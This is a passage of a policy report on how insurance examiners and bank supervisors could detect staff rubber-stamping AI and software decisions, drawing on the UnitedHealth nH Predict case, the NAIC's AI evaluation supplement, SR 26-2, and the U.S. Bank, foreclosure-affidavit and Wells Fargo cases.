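The case is still at the evidence stage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence. At a hearing on 1 September, the court extended that deadline to 14 October and let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September. In July, Ross and Herman gave December 2027 as the trial date.

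### How the evidence came out

The 1% target became public through a leak. According to the Goldsmith Awards' page on *Denied by AI*, STAT's investigation began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home and drew on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. The Senate's inquiry followed STAT's reporting, and the Lokken court then cited the Senate's report in explaining why older records were relevant. Without the leak, the later inquiries might have started much later or not at all.

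Each route has a weakness. Leaked documents can be revealing, but outsiders can't tell what else was in the files. The Senate could ask for far more, but its report came out almost two years after the last full year of refusal data it covered. Discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must give evidence to the other, can reach pay and disciplinary records. But it takes years, its scope depends on which legal claims survive, and the documents may stay confidential if the parties settle.

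The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, audits Medicare Advantage insurers every year, and state insurance regulators have their own powers to examine insurers. In 2015 CMS cited 56% of the contracts it audited for clinically inappropriate refusals. But it did not require insurers to break down their refusals by type of care. When UnitedHealthcare's refusals for post-acute care more than doubled, the figures it gave CMS would have shown only a rise in its overall refusal rate from 7.3% to 7.6%.

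CMS said its 2024 audits would use doctors to review refused requests. This should help CMS find refusals that break Medicare's rules, although the Senate report doubts that it will review enough requests. The reviews wouldn't necessarily expose a target like naviHealth's. A doctor reading a file may see that the patient needed another week of care, but the file is unlikely to show that the coordinator could have been disciplined for allowing it.

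## What can insurance examiners find out about reliance on AI?

State insurance regulators in the US can demand the kind of records that became public in UnitedHealth's case through a leak and a lawsuit. Most states base their examination laws on a model law that gives examiners free access to an insurer's books, papers and computer records, and lets them question its officers and employees under oath. An examiner who suspects that claims staff defer to AI could ask for their bonus scheme at the start of the examination.

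She couldn't do much for the Medicare Advantage patients whose care nH Predict may have affected, because federal law leaves states little power over those plans beyond licensing them and checking that they are solvent. It also largely stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. But state examiners can look at other health insurance, and at life, disability, car and home insurance.

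### How an examination works

A market-conduct examination is a state regulator's inspection of how an insurer treats its customers, whereas a financial examination checks whether the insurer can pay its debts. For market conduct, examiners generally follow the *Market Regulation Handbook* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work.

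Regulators usually start with data they already hold. Insurers file annual figures, such as how many claims they closed without payment and how long they took to pay the rest. Regulators compare these across companies and look for unusual numbers of complaints. A warning sign may lead only to a letter asking for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, regulators can examine one subject, such as disability claims, or the whole business. Several states can also examine a company together.

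The examiners then send a data call, a request for a list of every claim in a given period. They draw random samples from the list, often separately for paid and refused claims, and read the files. They check whether the insurer investigated each claim, decided it on time, recorded its reasons and followed both the policy and the law. When something looks wrong, they send the insurer a written criticism, and the insurer can reply with an explanation or a missing document.

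Examiners tolerate some errors, for both practical and legal reasons. The handbook's benchmark error rate is 7% for claims and 10% for most other activities. Under many states' laws, a bad claims practice is a violation only if the insurer commits it flagrantly or often enough to suggest a general business practice. States can still act on errors below the benchmark.

The invented insurer with one-minute reviews would probably pass. It makes 45 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, or 4.5%, even though its staff accept 90% of the model's errors. If examiners drew 100 claims at random and spotted every mistake, they would have about an 8% chance of finding the eight errors needed to exceed the benchmark.

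The insurer would probably fail if examiners sampled refused claims separately. Of the 45 wrong decisions, 30 are refusals of valid claims. If the insurer refuses 200 of every 1,000 claims, 15% of its refusals are wrong. Six of the 30 depend on a medical record that nobody sent in, so examiners reading the file would miss those too. The other 24 still make up 12% of refusals.

The examiners would then know that the insurer refuses too many valid claims, but not that its staff had one minute per claim or lost pay for disagreeing with the model. To find that out, they would have to look beyond the files. They can ask for training manuals, internal audits and pay plans, and interview claims staff and managers. They may not need a special request to estimate caseloads, because if the list of claims shows who decided each one and when, they can count how many each reviewer closed in a day.

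At the end of an examination, the examiners write a report. Under the NAIC's model law, the company has up to 30 days to respond before the head of the state's insurance department decides whether to adopt the report. The department can order the company to change its procedures, and many cases end in a settlement with a fine or payments to customers.

### Two examinations of how insurers managed claims

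The examination of UnumProvident, then the largest disability insurer in the US, shows that regulators can go well beyond correcting individual files. News programmes and lawsuits had accused the company of cutting off people who were too ill to work. In 2003, Maine, Massachusetts and Tennessee, the home states of its main insurance subsidiaries, led a joint examination of its claims handling.

The November 2004 settlement listed four concerns about how the company reached decisions: it relied too heavily on its own medical staff, interpreted the reports of claimants' doctors unfairly, failed to consider all of a person's conditions together, and put too much of the burden of proof on claimants. The first is a form of over-reliance, though on in-house doctors rather than an AI.

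UnumProvident paid a $15 million fine and had to change its claims procedures, strengthen its board's oversight and offer a fresh review to roughly 200,000 people whose claims it had refused or ended. It faced another $145 million fine if it failed to comply. It later changed about four in ten of the decisions it reassessed. Because claimants had to ask for the review, that figure, like the results of appeals, is not an error rate for all its refusals. The review was still a much better remedy than a fine alone, because people who should have received benefits could get them.

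The second examination concerned Colossus, a program that Allstate, a large car and home insurer, used to help value injury claims. An adjuster entered a person's injuries and treatment, and the program suggested a settlement range. Insurers "tune" Colossus with claims they have settled before, so the same injury can produce different figures at different companies.

In a 2010 settlement with more than 40 states, regulators criticised Allstate for tuning the software inconsistently across regions and for weaknesses in how managers oversaw it. Allstate paid $10 million and agreed to tune it more uniformly and supervise its use more closely. The regulators did not establish that Allstate had systematically underpaid injured people, and the company did not have to reopen old claims.

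These cases are good evidence that examiners can investigate how a company manages its claims, but weaker evidence that they can detect reliance on software. At UnumProvident, the pattern concerned how people judged medical evidence, and at Allstate the main criticism was of how the company set up and supervised Colossus. The software could have been badly tuned whether adjusters always accepted its suggested range or often departed from it, so bad tuning does not show how much they relied on it.

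### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) explains that the bulletin is guidance under existing law and that each state decides whether to issue it. In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that decisions made with AI must obey the same laws as any others. They also expect insurers to have a written program for governing AI, and they list the records an examiner may request. A lawyer on a June 2026 NAIC panel said that 25 states had adopted the bulletin (NAIC, 2026).

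The NAIC then wrote a set of questions for examiners, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, and the NAIC renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in July. Regulators can use it in market-conduct examinations, financial examinations or less formal reviews. Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) published at the end of August, has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it could reveal about reliance |
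|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, what they do, and an inventory of models with risk ratings | Which decisions involve AI |
| B | Its program for governing AI, described in a narrative or a checklist | Whether people take part in decisions, and whether the company cut staff |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its purpose, limits, testing and any action by regulators | Whether the model decides, advises or only informs |
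| D | The sources and uses of 24 named types of data, from aerial images to weather | Nothing directly |

Exhibit B comes closest to a deployer audit. In the narrative version, regulators ask about AI that directly affects consumers. The insurer should explain whether there is a "human in the loop", whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how staff find and fix errors, and whether the company reduced staffing when it introduced the system.

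The answers could be more useful when examiners read them together. Suppose an insurer says that a person reviews every refusal, that volumes are high, and that it cut its reviewers from 50 to 20 when it introduced the AI. If the number of reviews stayed the same, each remaining reviewer now has two and a half times as many. This doesn't prove that the checking is careless, because the AI may have made each review quicker, but it would give examiners a good reason to ask for time records. Asking about staff cuts would not identify an insurer that never had enough reviewers, since it could truthfully report no reduction.

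Regulators seem to have added these points after the pilot began. The equivalent question in an earlier draft, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), covered only whether an AI system directly caused a material consumer impact. NAIC staff list the new guidance in a summary of changes, the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, and say that pilot feedback informed the revised questions in Exhibit B.

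But these questions appear only in the narrative version. The checklist covers 16 subjects, including employee training, consumer complaints and vendor oversight, but does not mention human review or staffing. A regulator who chose the checklist would have to add those questions herself.

Regulators do not ask for override rates, time per case, reviewers' caseloads or how the company pays reviewers in either version, or in Exhibits A, C or D. The hypothetical one-minute insurer could answer every question honestly and report that a human makes each decision without mentioning the minute or the penalty.

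### Which systems would examiners notice?

Much of what examiners can find out about reliance on AI depends on how an insurer classifies its own software. The NAIC distinguishes three roles for AI. In "automation" no human is involved, in "augmentation" the AI suggests an answer or advises the person who decides, and in "support" it provides information without suggesting a decision. Only automation and augmentation can count as having a direct consumer impact.

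An insurer could describe a tool as support even if it strongly influences decisions. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide, but if staff had a target for keeping patients' stays close to its estimates, it would work more like a recommendation. An examiner who saw such a target probably wouldn't accept the label "support", but might if they looked only at the software's output.

The definitions may create another gap for simple programs. An "AI system" is any machine-based system that can generate outputs such as recommendations, which seems broad enough to cover Cigna's PxDx, but an "AI model" has to learn from data. In Exhibit A, insurers report the number of systems in use but count consumer impact by model. They might therefore count a program that refuses claims by applying fixed rules as a system in use but leave it out of the consumer impact figures, even if doctors approve its refusals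 without reviewing them.

Insurers also set the criteria for the high-risk models they describe in Exhibit C, and they should consider materiality in those criteria. The NAIC defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the company's finances. A tool that wrongly refused 1,000 claims worth $300 each would cost patients $300,000, which could be trivial to a large insurer. Regulators can ask how the company rated its risks, and a good examiner would check whether it had considered the effect on customers as well as on its own finances.

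Regulators want insurers to rate "inherent risk", the risk before any safeguards, so an insurer shouldn't be able to call a claims model low-risk merely because a person reviews its output. This is sensible because the examiner doesn't yet know how good that review is.

### What came out of the pilot

Some of the 12 states added the supplement to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. According to the NAIC's minutes, by June some states were reviewing answers to Exhibits A and B, at least one had moved on to Exhibit C, and others had not sent anything. The states held weekly calls and received training in data science and AI governance.

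Over the summer, the NAIC's reports on the pilot were mainly about the questionnaire. Regulators found they could adapt it to individual companies but needed clearer definitions of materiality and of a company's AI program. Commissioner Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, who chairs the NAIC's working group on AI, said in August that written feedback from companies would also inform the revisions. The minutes contain no figures on how often insurers' staff correct AI or how long they spend checking it. The states had not asked for those figures in the standard questions, though each state could add questions of its own.

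The insurers' answers are confidential, so the public may never learn what individual companies reported. Regulators could still publish combined figures, such as the share of insurers that cut claims staff after introducing AI. Separate figures for each type of decision would be more informative than a single figure for the whole industry, in which a rise like the one in UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care could go unnoticed.

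The NAIC planned two more drafts after version 5.0. It scheduled 30 days of public comment in September and another 14 days on version 6.0 in October, and planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the national meeting in November 2026. Adoption would make the supplement part of examiners' standard resources, but regulators would still decide when to use its optional exhibits.

California, one of the pilot states, also announced its own survey of insurers in November 2026. The survey covers how insurers use and govern AI, what outside vendors do and how AI affects insurers' operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Answers are due on 30 December, and a public workshop on 15 December will cover human oversight, among other subjects. The state's insurance department will use the results to decide whether it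 needs new safeguards or guidance.

The questions on operations could reveal changes in staffing and workload. A survey is a reasonable way to choose which insurers to examine, but it relies on companies' descriptions of themselves. The department would need records or interviews to check whether a reviewer who officially has 15 minutes per claim really gets that time.

### What insurers object to

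Insurers opposed parts of the pilot before it began. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* quotes a letter of 5 December 2025 from trade groups representing most kinds of insurer. The groups complained that regulators could choose whether to take part but companies could not. They also objected that the pilot had no set length, that it might start before the public could comment on the final questions, and that a company could apparently face penalties for anything regulators found.

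Regulators answered some of this. In the pilot plan, they set an end date of September 2026 and promised to protect answers under each state's confidentiality rules. States would coordinate to avoid repeating requests, and would spend more time on high-risk systems than on back-office software. In version 5.0, an insurer can point to an answer it has already given another state, and the regulator may accept that answer if it is still current.

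Regulators did not promise immunity, and the plan says the pilot does not stop states from taking other regulatory action on AI. *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a legal guide from Mondaq, advises companies to treat a request as an early examination that may affect what regulators look at next. Withholding immunity has a drawback, because the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to answer cautiously just when regulators are trying to learn. But a blanket promise would have been worse. If an insurer disclosed that nobody was reading the claims it refused, regulators could hardly ignore that just because they had asked as part of a pilot.

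Confidentiality is a more practical worry. The NAIC had a cybersecurity incident in the summer of 2026, which raised concerns about a separate database it plans to build, according to its *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Companies would submit their answers to the AI questions to individual states, but a detailed inventory of their models could still be valuable to a competitor or a hacker. Override rates and caseloads seem less sensitive because they reveal little about how a model works.

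The American Council of Life Insurers, whose 275 members hold 93% of the industry's assets, sent more detailed objections in July. It asked regulators to separate the questions for market-conduct examiners from those for financial examiners. Regulators had considered this in December 2025, when one said that financial risk and harm to consumers are inseparable (NAIC, 2026). NAIC official Miguel Romero gave a more practical reason for keeping a single tool. He said regulators lacked the resources for two at the time and could split it later.

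The council also called Exhibit D burdensome and asked regulators to drop it. The regulators kept it in version 5.0, though they accepted some of the council's smaller requests, such as removing legal and compliance work from the list in Exhibit A. Dropping Exhibit D would barely weaken an investigation of over-reliance, because a reviewer can defer to a model regardless of what data the model uses. A few questions about review times would probably take insurers less work to answer than listing their data sources.

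A longer argument concerned generalised linear models, statistical methods that insurers have used for decades, especially to set prices. The council wanted to exclude them because their workings are transparent and regulators already review many of them. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, argued that they are not AI because people specify their structure in advance. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries replied that the label makes no difference to the consumer. Regulators kept these models in version 5.0 but gave them their own columns. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that the pilot's scope was growing.

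Sadkin has the better argument where staff use the output to decide about individuals. The council cited a European regulator's view that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model. If that is right, examiners have reason to ask less about the formula and more about the people using it. A claims reviewer with one minute to decide can follow a score without checking it, even when the formula is transparent.

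### Asking to see a changed decision

In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, suggested a test to the NAIC's working group. An insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging an AI's result, changing it or stopping the process. He also asked whether reviewers have the information, time and authority to question the result. He offered these as ideas for discussion, and AM Best has not made them part of its ratings.

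He argued that a policy alone is not enough, since two companies with the same policy can govern AI very differently. When regulators later asked what insurers tell him about governance, he said they most consistently say that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation. In July, discussing AI summaries of claims notes, Sadkin had argued that the tool needs less governance because an adjuster can read the original notes. That argument depends on whether the adjuster has time to read the 10 or 20 notes that the summary was meant to save her from reading.

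Asking an insurer for an example of an override takes little effort and could reveal that it has never overridden its AI. The example could also show who objected, how long the change took and whether a supervisor had to approve it. But even an insurer that relies heavily on its AI could easily provide one. The invented one-minute insurer overrides five recommendations in every 1,000, yet it accepts 90% of the model's errors.

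The company would also choose the example. An examiner could instead ask how many recommendations the AI made in a particular month and how many were overridden, then read a random sample of the overrides. She could do the same with refusals that customers later got reversed, to see whether the first reviewer had questioned the AI.

A long list of changed decisions wouldn't show that the changes were improvements. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society reminded regulators in July that two claims examiners can reach different results on an identical claim. In August, Commissioner Michael Yaworsky of Florida described a health insurer's comparison in which an almost fully automated process gave more accurate results than the insurer's usual one. Most people he had discussed this with still wanted substantial human involvement. Regulators may decide that customers are entitled to a human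 decision even if some accuracy is lost, but they would need to re-review a sample of claims to know how much.

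## What do bank supervisors examine besides the model?

Bank supervisors can ask for much the same records as insurance examiners, but they return regularly. Federal law requires an on-site examination of most US banks every 12 or 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. If a bank promises to hire more loan reviewers, its supervisor can check a few months later whether it did, which an auditor hired for a single review usually can't do.

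Three federal agencies do most of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They can order changes as well as recommend them. The *Statement for the Record* (2011) describes Federal Reserve orders that required mortgage companies to submit their plans for approval and report on progress every quarter.

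The agencies normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential and handle most problems in private, so the public hears mainly about those that end in a formal order. Secrecy may make banks more candid, but it also means outsiders can't count how often a supervisor notices an overworked review team and gets the bank to fix it. The well-known cases are probably the ones where the problem wasn't noticed or fixed soon enough.

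### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing model risk (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its covering letter that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a copy of the version the FDIC adopted in 2017, links incentives to pay and corporate culture, and influence to explicit authority and support from senior managers.

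An analyst who finds a fault in a lending model needs a reason to report it, the skill to demonstrate it and enough standing to get it fixed. A loan officer who thinks the model is wrong about one applicant needs much the same, but the agencies were writing mainly about the analyst. A bank could have followed the guidance on challenge by having an independent, well-paid validation team, even if its loan officers had only one minute per application.

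In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, including those whose inputs are expert judgement | Only "complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
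| The risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Adverse *financial* consequences |
| Who can challenge a model | People with incentives, competence and influence, whom pay and culture should support | People with expertise, independence, standing and influence |
| Challenge from the model's users | Useful, but often weak or one-sided, because users care most about their own results and pay | Useful, with no warning about users' motives |
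| Overrides | Banks should examine the reasons and track the results | No passage on overrides |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

The missing passage on overrides matters most for a deployer audit, although the 2011 version was of limited help. The agencies treated a high override rate as a likely sign of a poor model, but didn't warn that a very low rate might be a sign of poor checking. The hypothetical insurer with one-minute reviews, where staff override 0.5% of outputs, would not have concerned them.

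Their advice to track how overrides turn out was better, because it separates good overrides from bad ones, but a bank can follow it only in part. Suppose a model recommends refusing 500 applicants and loan officers approve 50 of them. After a few years the bank will know how many of the 50 repaid. It won't know whether the other 450 would have repaid, and any wrong refusals that staff accepted are among them. The bank would have to re-review some of those files, or lend small sums to a few of those applicants chosen at random, to find out.

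In SR 26-2 the agencies also dropped a useful warning they gave in 2011, that users are less likely to question an output that benefits them. A branch manager with a lending target, for example, will complain about a model that refuses too many of her customers but probably not about one that approves too many. The agencies now present feedback from users as a source of business insight, and mention incentives only as a possible conflict of interest, for example between the teams that build models and those that validate them.

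There is a reasonable case for shorter guidance. The agencies wanted banks to focus on the models that matter most, and the OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate every model annually. SR 26-2 doesn't stop a bank from tracking overrides, and an examiner can still ask for the figures, since her power to demand records doesn't come from the guidance. But if the bank never kept them, she can no longer cite guidance that told it to.

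The new guidance also covers less. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller ones that depend heavily on complex models. The FDIC's version of the old guidance had a general threshold of $1 billion. The new guidance still covers older kinds of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a conventional credit score but not to a language model that reads the same application and recommends a refusal. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls for such tools through their own risk management.

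Banks also face fewer consequences for ignoring the guidance, because the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the new guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public about AI, including generative and agentic AI, in a separate request for information "in the near future." Almost three months later, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

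### U.S. Bank's limits on alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. Investigators look into the alerts and report suspicious activity to the government. From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, limited the number of alerts to what its investigators could handle.

The details come from the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The bank ran 22 kinds of search on its transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets but only 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the bank worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels alone.

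The bank's own staff used "below-threshold testing" to measure what the software was missing. They took a sample of transactions that had fallen just short of the alert threshold and investigated them as if the software had raised an alert. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of these transactions over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the share regularly exceeded 25% and was sometimes as high as 80%. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more staff, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

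The 50% was strong evidence that the limit was too tight, but it doesn't mean that half of everything the bank ignored was suspicious. Transactions just below a cut-off are likely to be the most suspicious of those that miss it. When the bank later went back over six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about nine reports per 100 alerts. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the 50%, because one report may cover several alerts.

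Much of the other evidence came from internal memos. In December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". An OCC examiner repeatedly told the bank not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. Bank officials responded by hiding the limits. One employee left resource constraints out of meeting minutes, and the chief compliance officer deleted the alert caps from a presentation to the chief executive. Compliance staff generally told regulators about such weaknesses only when specifically asked.

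The penalties from all the agencies totalled $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). They also covered other failures, including the bank's delay in reporting a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business. An investigator had told supervisors about the customer's shell companies, but the bank still filed no report for two years, so a higher alert limit alone wouldn't have prevented every failure. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

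U.S. Bank's investigators never saw the missing alerts, so they had no chance to accept or reject the software's errors individually. The bank had adjusted the software to suppress those alerts and then relied on their absence. Below-threshold testing would also show whether an AI agent refers too few cases to people. If an agent refers its 500 least certain loan decisions each week, an auditor could have loan officers decide the next 100 from scratch. If the officers disagree with many of the agent's decisions, the agent should refer more cases.

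U.S. Bank's software might no longer count as a model under SR 26-2. FinCEN describes the software's searches as rules run against transaction data, and the agencies now exclude fixed-rule software unless it is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the model guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. But the law that U.S. Bank broke still applies, and it requires an adequate anti-money-laundering program whatever software the bank uses.

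### Affidavits that nobody had checked

In many US states, a company that wants to foreclose on a home must give the court a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, were signing these statements in bulk without checking them. The signers deferred to paperwork and company systems rather than to AI, but they were in much the same position as a claims reviewer who approves refusals she hasn't read.

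In the last quarter of that year, federal regulators examined 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. According to the Federal Reserve, examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files, studied each company's procedures and self-assessment, and interviewed the staff who prepared documents. They found that signers often hadn't personally checked the figures they swore to. Most servicers had too few staff or had recently hired people with little experience. Examiners also criticised an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines" and poor monitoring of workloads.

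The examiners learned about the signing mainly from the interviews and the companies' self-assessments, because an affidavit looks the same whether or not the signer has read the file. Staffing figures could have raised the suspicion earlier, through the same time check used for claims reviewers. The busiest servicers handled more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. If every action needed an affidavit and each took 15 minutes to check, a servicer would need more than 50 people doing nothing else.

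The files showed that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Examiners found only a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial agreement for lower payments. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also noted that regulators had found pervasive problems with documents but no widespread wrongful foreclosures. The examiners' sample was limited. They had picked files partly because of complaints or high local volumes and partly by judgement, hadn't checked each loan's full payment history, and said their work couldn't provide a reliable estimate of how many foreclosures were wrong.

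To get that estimate, the agencies ordered all 14 companies to hire independent firms to review foreclosure actions from 2009 and 2010, and to compensate people who had lost money. The reviews were slow and very expensive. In 2013 regulators ended them at most of the servicers, which instead paid about $3.6 billion to 4.2 million borrowers, many of whom had probably suffered no loss from the errors. The Federal Reserve had separately fined five banking groups $766.5 million in 2012. File re-review works well on a sample, but when it is used to compensate millions of people, it can use up money that would otherwise go to them.

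### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo set its branch staff high targets for selling accounts and cards, and their pay and jobs depended on meeting them. Many staff opened accounts without asking the customer. Sometimes they moved a customer's money into the new account to make it look genuine, then moved it back.

Consultants hired by the bank searched its data for the pattern these transfers left, and identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and some 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Some customers may have authorised an account or application and then changed their minds, so the totals may include genuine ones. The bank had also fired about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices. The thousands of similar dismissals pointed to the sales targets as a cause, although managers could treat each one as a case of individual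 dishonesty.

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the OCC and the Los Angeles city attorney announced penalties of $185 million against Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing from 2018 until June 2025. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

Supervisors could have acted much sooner. An internal OCC review published in 2017 found that by January 2010 examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints relating to sales incentives. When they asked the executive who ran the branches about the complaints, she replied that the bank encouraged staff to complain and dealt with what they reported. The review found no record that examiners had looked into the cause or tested her answer. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in 2013, almost three years before the penalties.

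Examiners could use guidance from June 2010, in which the banking agencies told banks to balance risk and reward in their incentive schemes, make the schemes compatible with effective controls, and have the board oversee them. The guidance covered groups of ordinary employees, such as loan officers, whose shared pay scheme could lead them collectively to expose the bank to serious risk. But it was about danger to the bank, and Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts had cost customers only a few million dollars in fees, while the bank was earning over $20 billion a year. A supervisor who looked only for threats to the bank's finances could have dismissed the pay scheme as harmless until the scandal itself became expensive.

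### What carries over to AI

In all three cases, the evidence existed long before the penalties. U.S. Bank acknowledged in its documents as early as 2005 that staffing determined its alert limits. This is encouraging for deployer audits, because a company that pushes its staff to agree with an AI may well leave similar memos, complaints and targets behind. The U.S. Bank case also shows that an examiner should ask specifically for the caseloads and for any test of what the reviewers miss.

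Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, though. Many departments tell their managers that they are understaffed, and most probably don't end up in a scandal. Supervisory findings are confidential, so nobody outside the agencies can work out how often a memo like U.S. Bank's comes before serious harm.

Violations were also easier to recognise in these cases. An account that the customer never requested is wrong whatever her circumstances, and an affidavit is false if the signer swears to knowledge she doesn't have. But a loan officer who accepts an AI's recommendation in ten seconds may have broken no rule, and the decision may be correct. Customers are also less likely to notice a mistaken loan decision than a credit card they never requested, which is hard to miss when it arrives in the post, because an applicant who is wrongly refused may assume that she didn't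 qualify.

The cases give little evidence of how much harm better working conditions would have prevented. Regulators didn't compare the 14 servicers with a well-staffed one, or Wells Fargo's branches with branches that had no sales goals. U.S. Bank came closest when it reran its monitoring without the limits, but that measured the effect of more alerts, not of more time for each one.

### Where supervision is heading

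By June 2026, US examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. Some bank leaders are also starting to worry about over-reliance, in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of a system that is usually right (Crosman, 2026, *Another potential AI problem*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

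*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners don't have to wait for new rules, because some of their existing tools will do. The cases above support this argument on staffing and pay, as supervisors needed no special rules on software to fine U.S. Bank.

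In November, the OCC filled part of the gap left by SR 26-2 with a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence", including in the title of its announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers everyday uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and one of its 16 components is human oversight. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The amount of human involvement may depend on factors such as the volume of cases.

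The phrase "practical ability" gives examiners a good reason to ask about caseloads. However, the OCC (2026) also lets banks consider the degree of human oversight when they classify a system's risk. A bank could then give an AI lending agent a lower risk rating because employees approve its decisions, and examiners might look less closely at an approval step that takes seconds. The insurance regulators avoid this problem by rating the risk before considering any safeguards. The OCC's framework also creates no enforceable standards.

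Other changes make it harder for examiners to get a bank to act on what they find. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice largely by its likely effect on the bank's own financial condition. Under that definition, regulators could rarely use the power reserved in SR 26-2's footnote against a bank that wrongly refused small loans to 1,000 people, unless it had also broken a law such as the ban on credit discrimination. Supporters argue that supervisors had spent too much time on paperwork and too little on the risks that make banks fail. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that set a higher standard for criticising banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

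In November 2025, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with lighter expectations for those that use AI less. The proposal covers generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The authority's guidelines aren't law either, but it can consider a firm's failure to observe them when it assesses how risky the firm is.

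Rating reliance separately would help an examiner find the systems where weak human review could do the most damage. But the institution would assign the rating itself, based on the role it intends the AI to have. A bank that intended its loan officers to make the final decision might report moderate reliance even if the officers accepted almost every wrong recommendation. The Singaporean examiner would still need the override records and a sample of files to detect this.

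## Why did New York City's hiring-audit law reveal so little?

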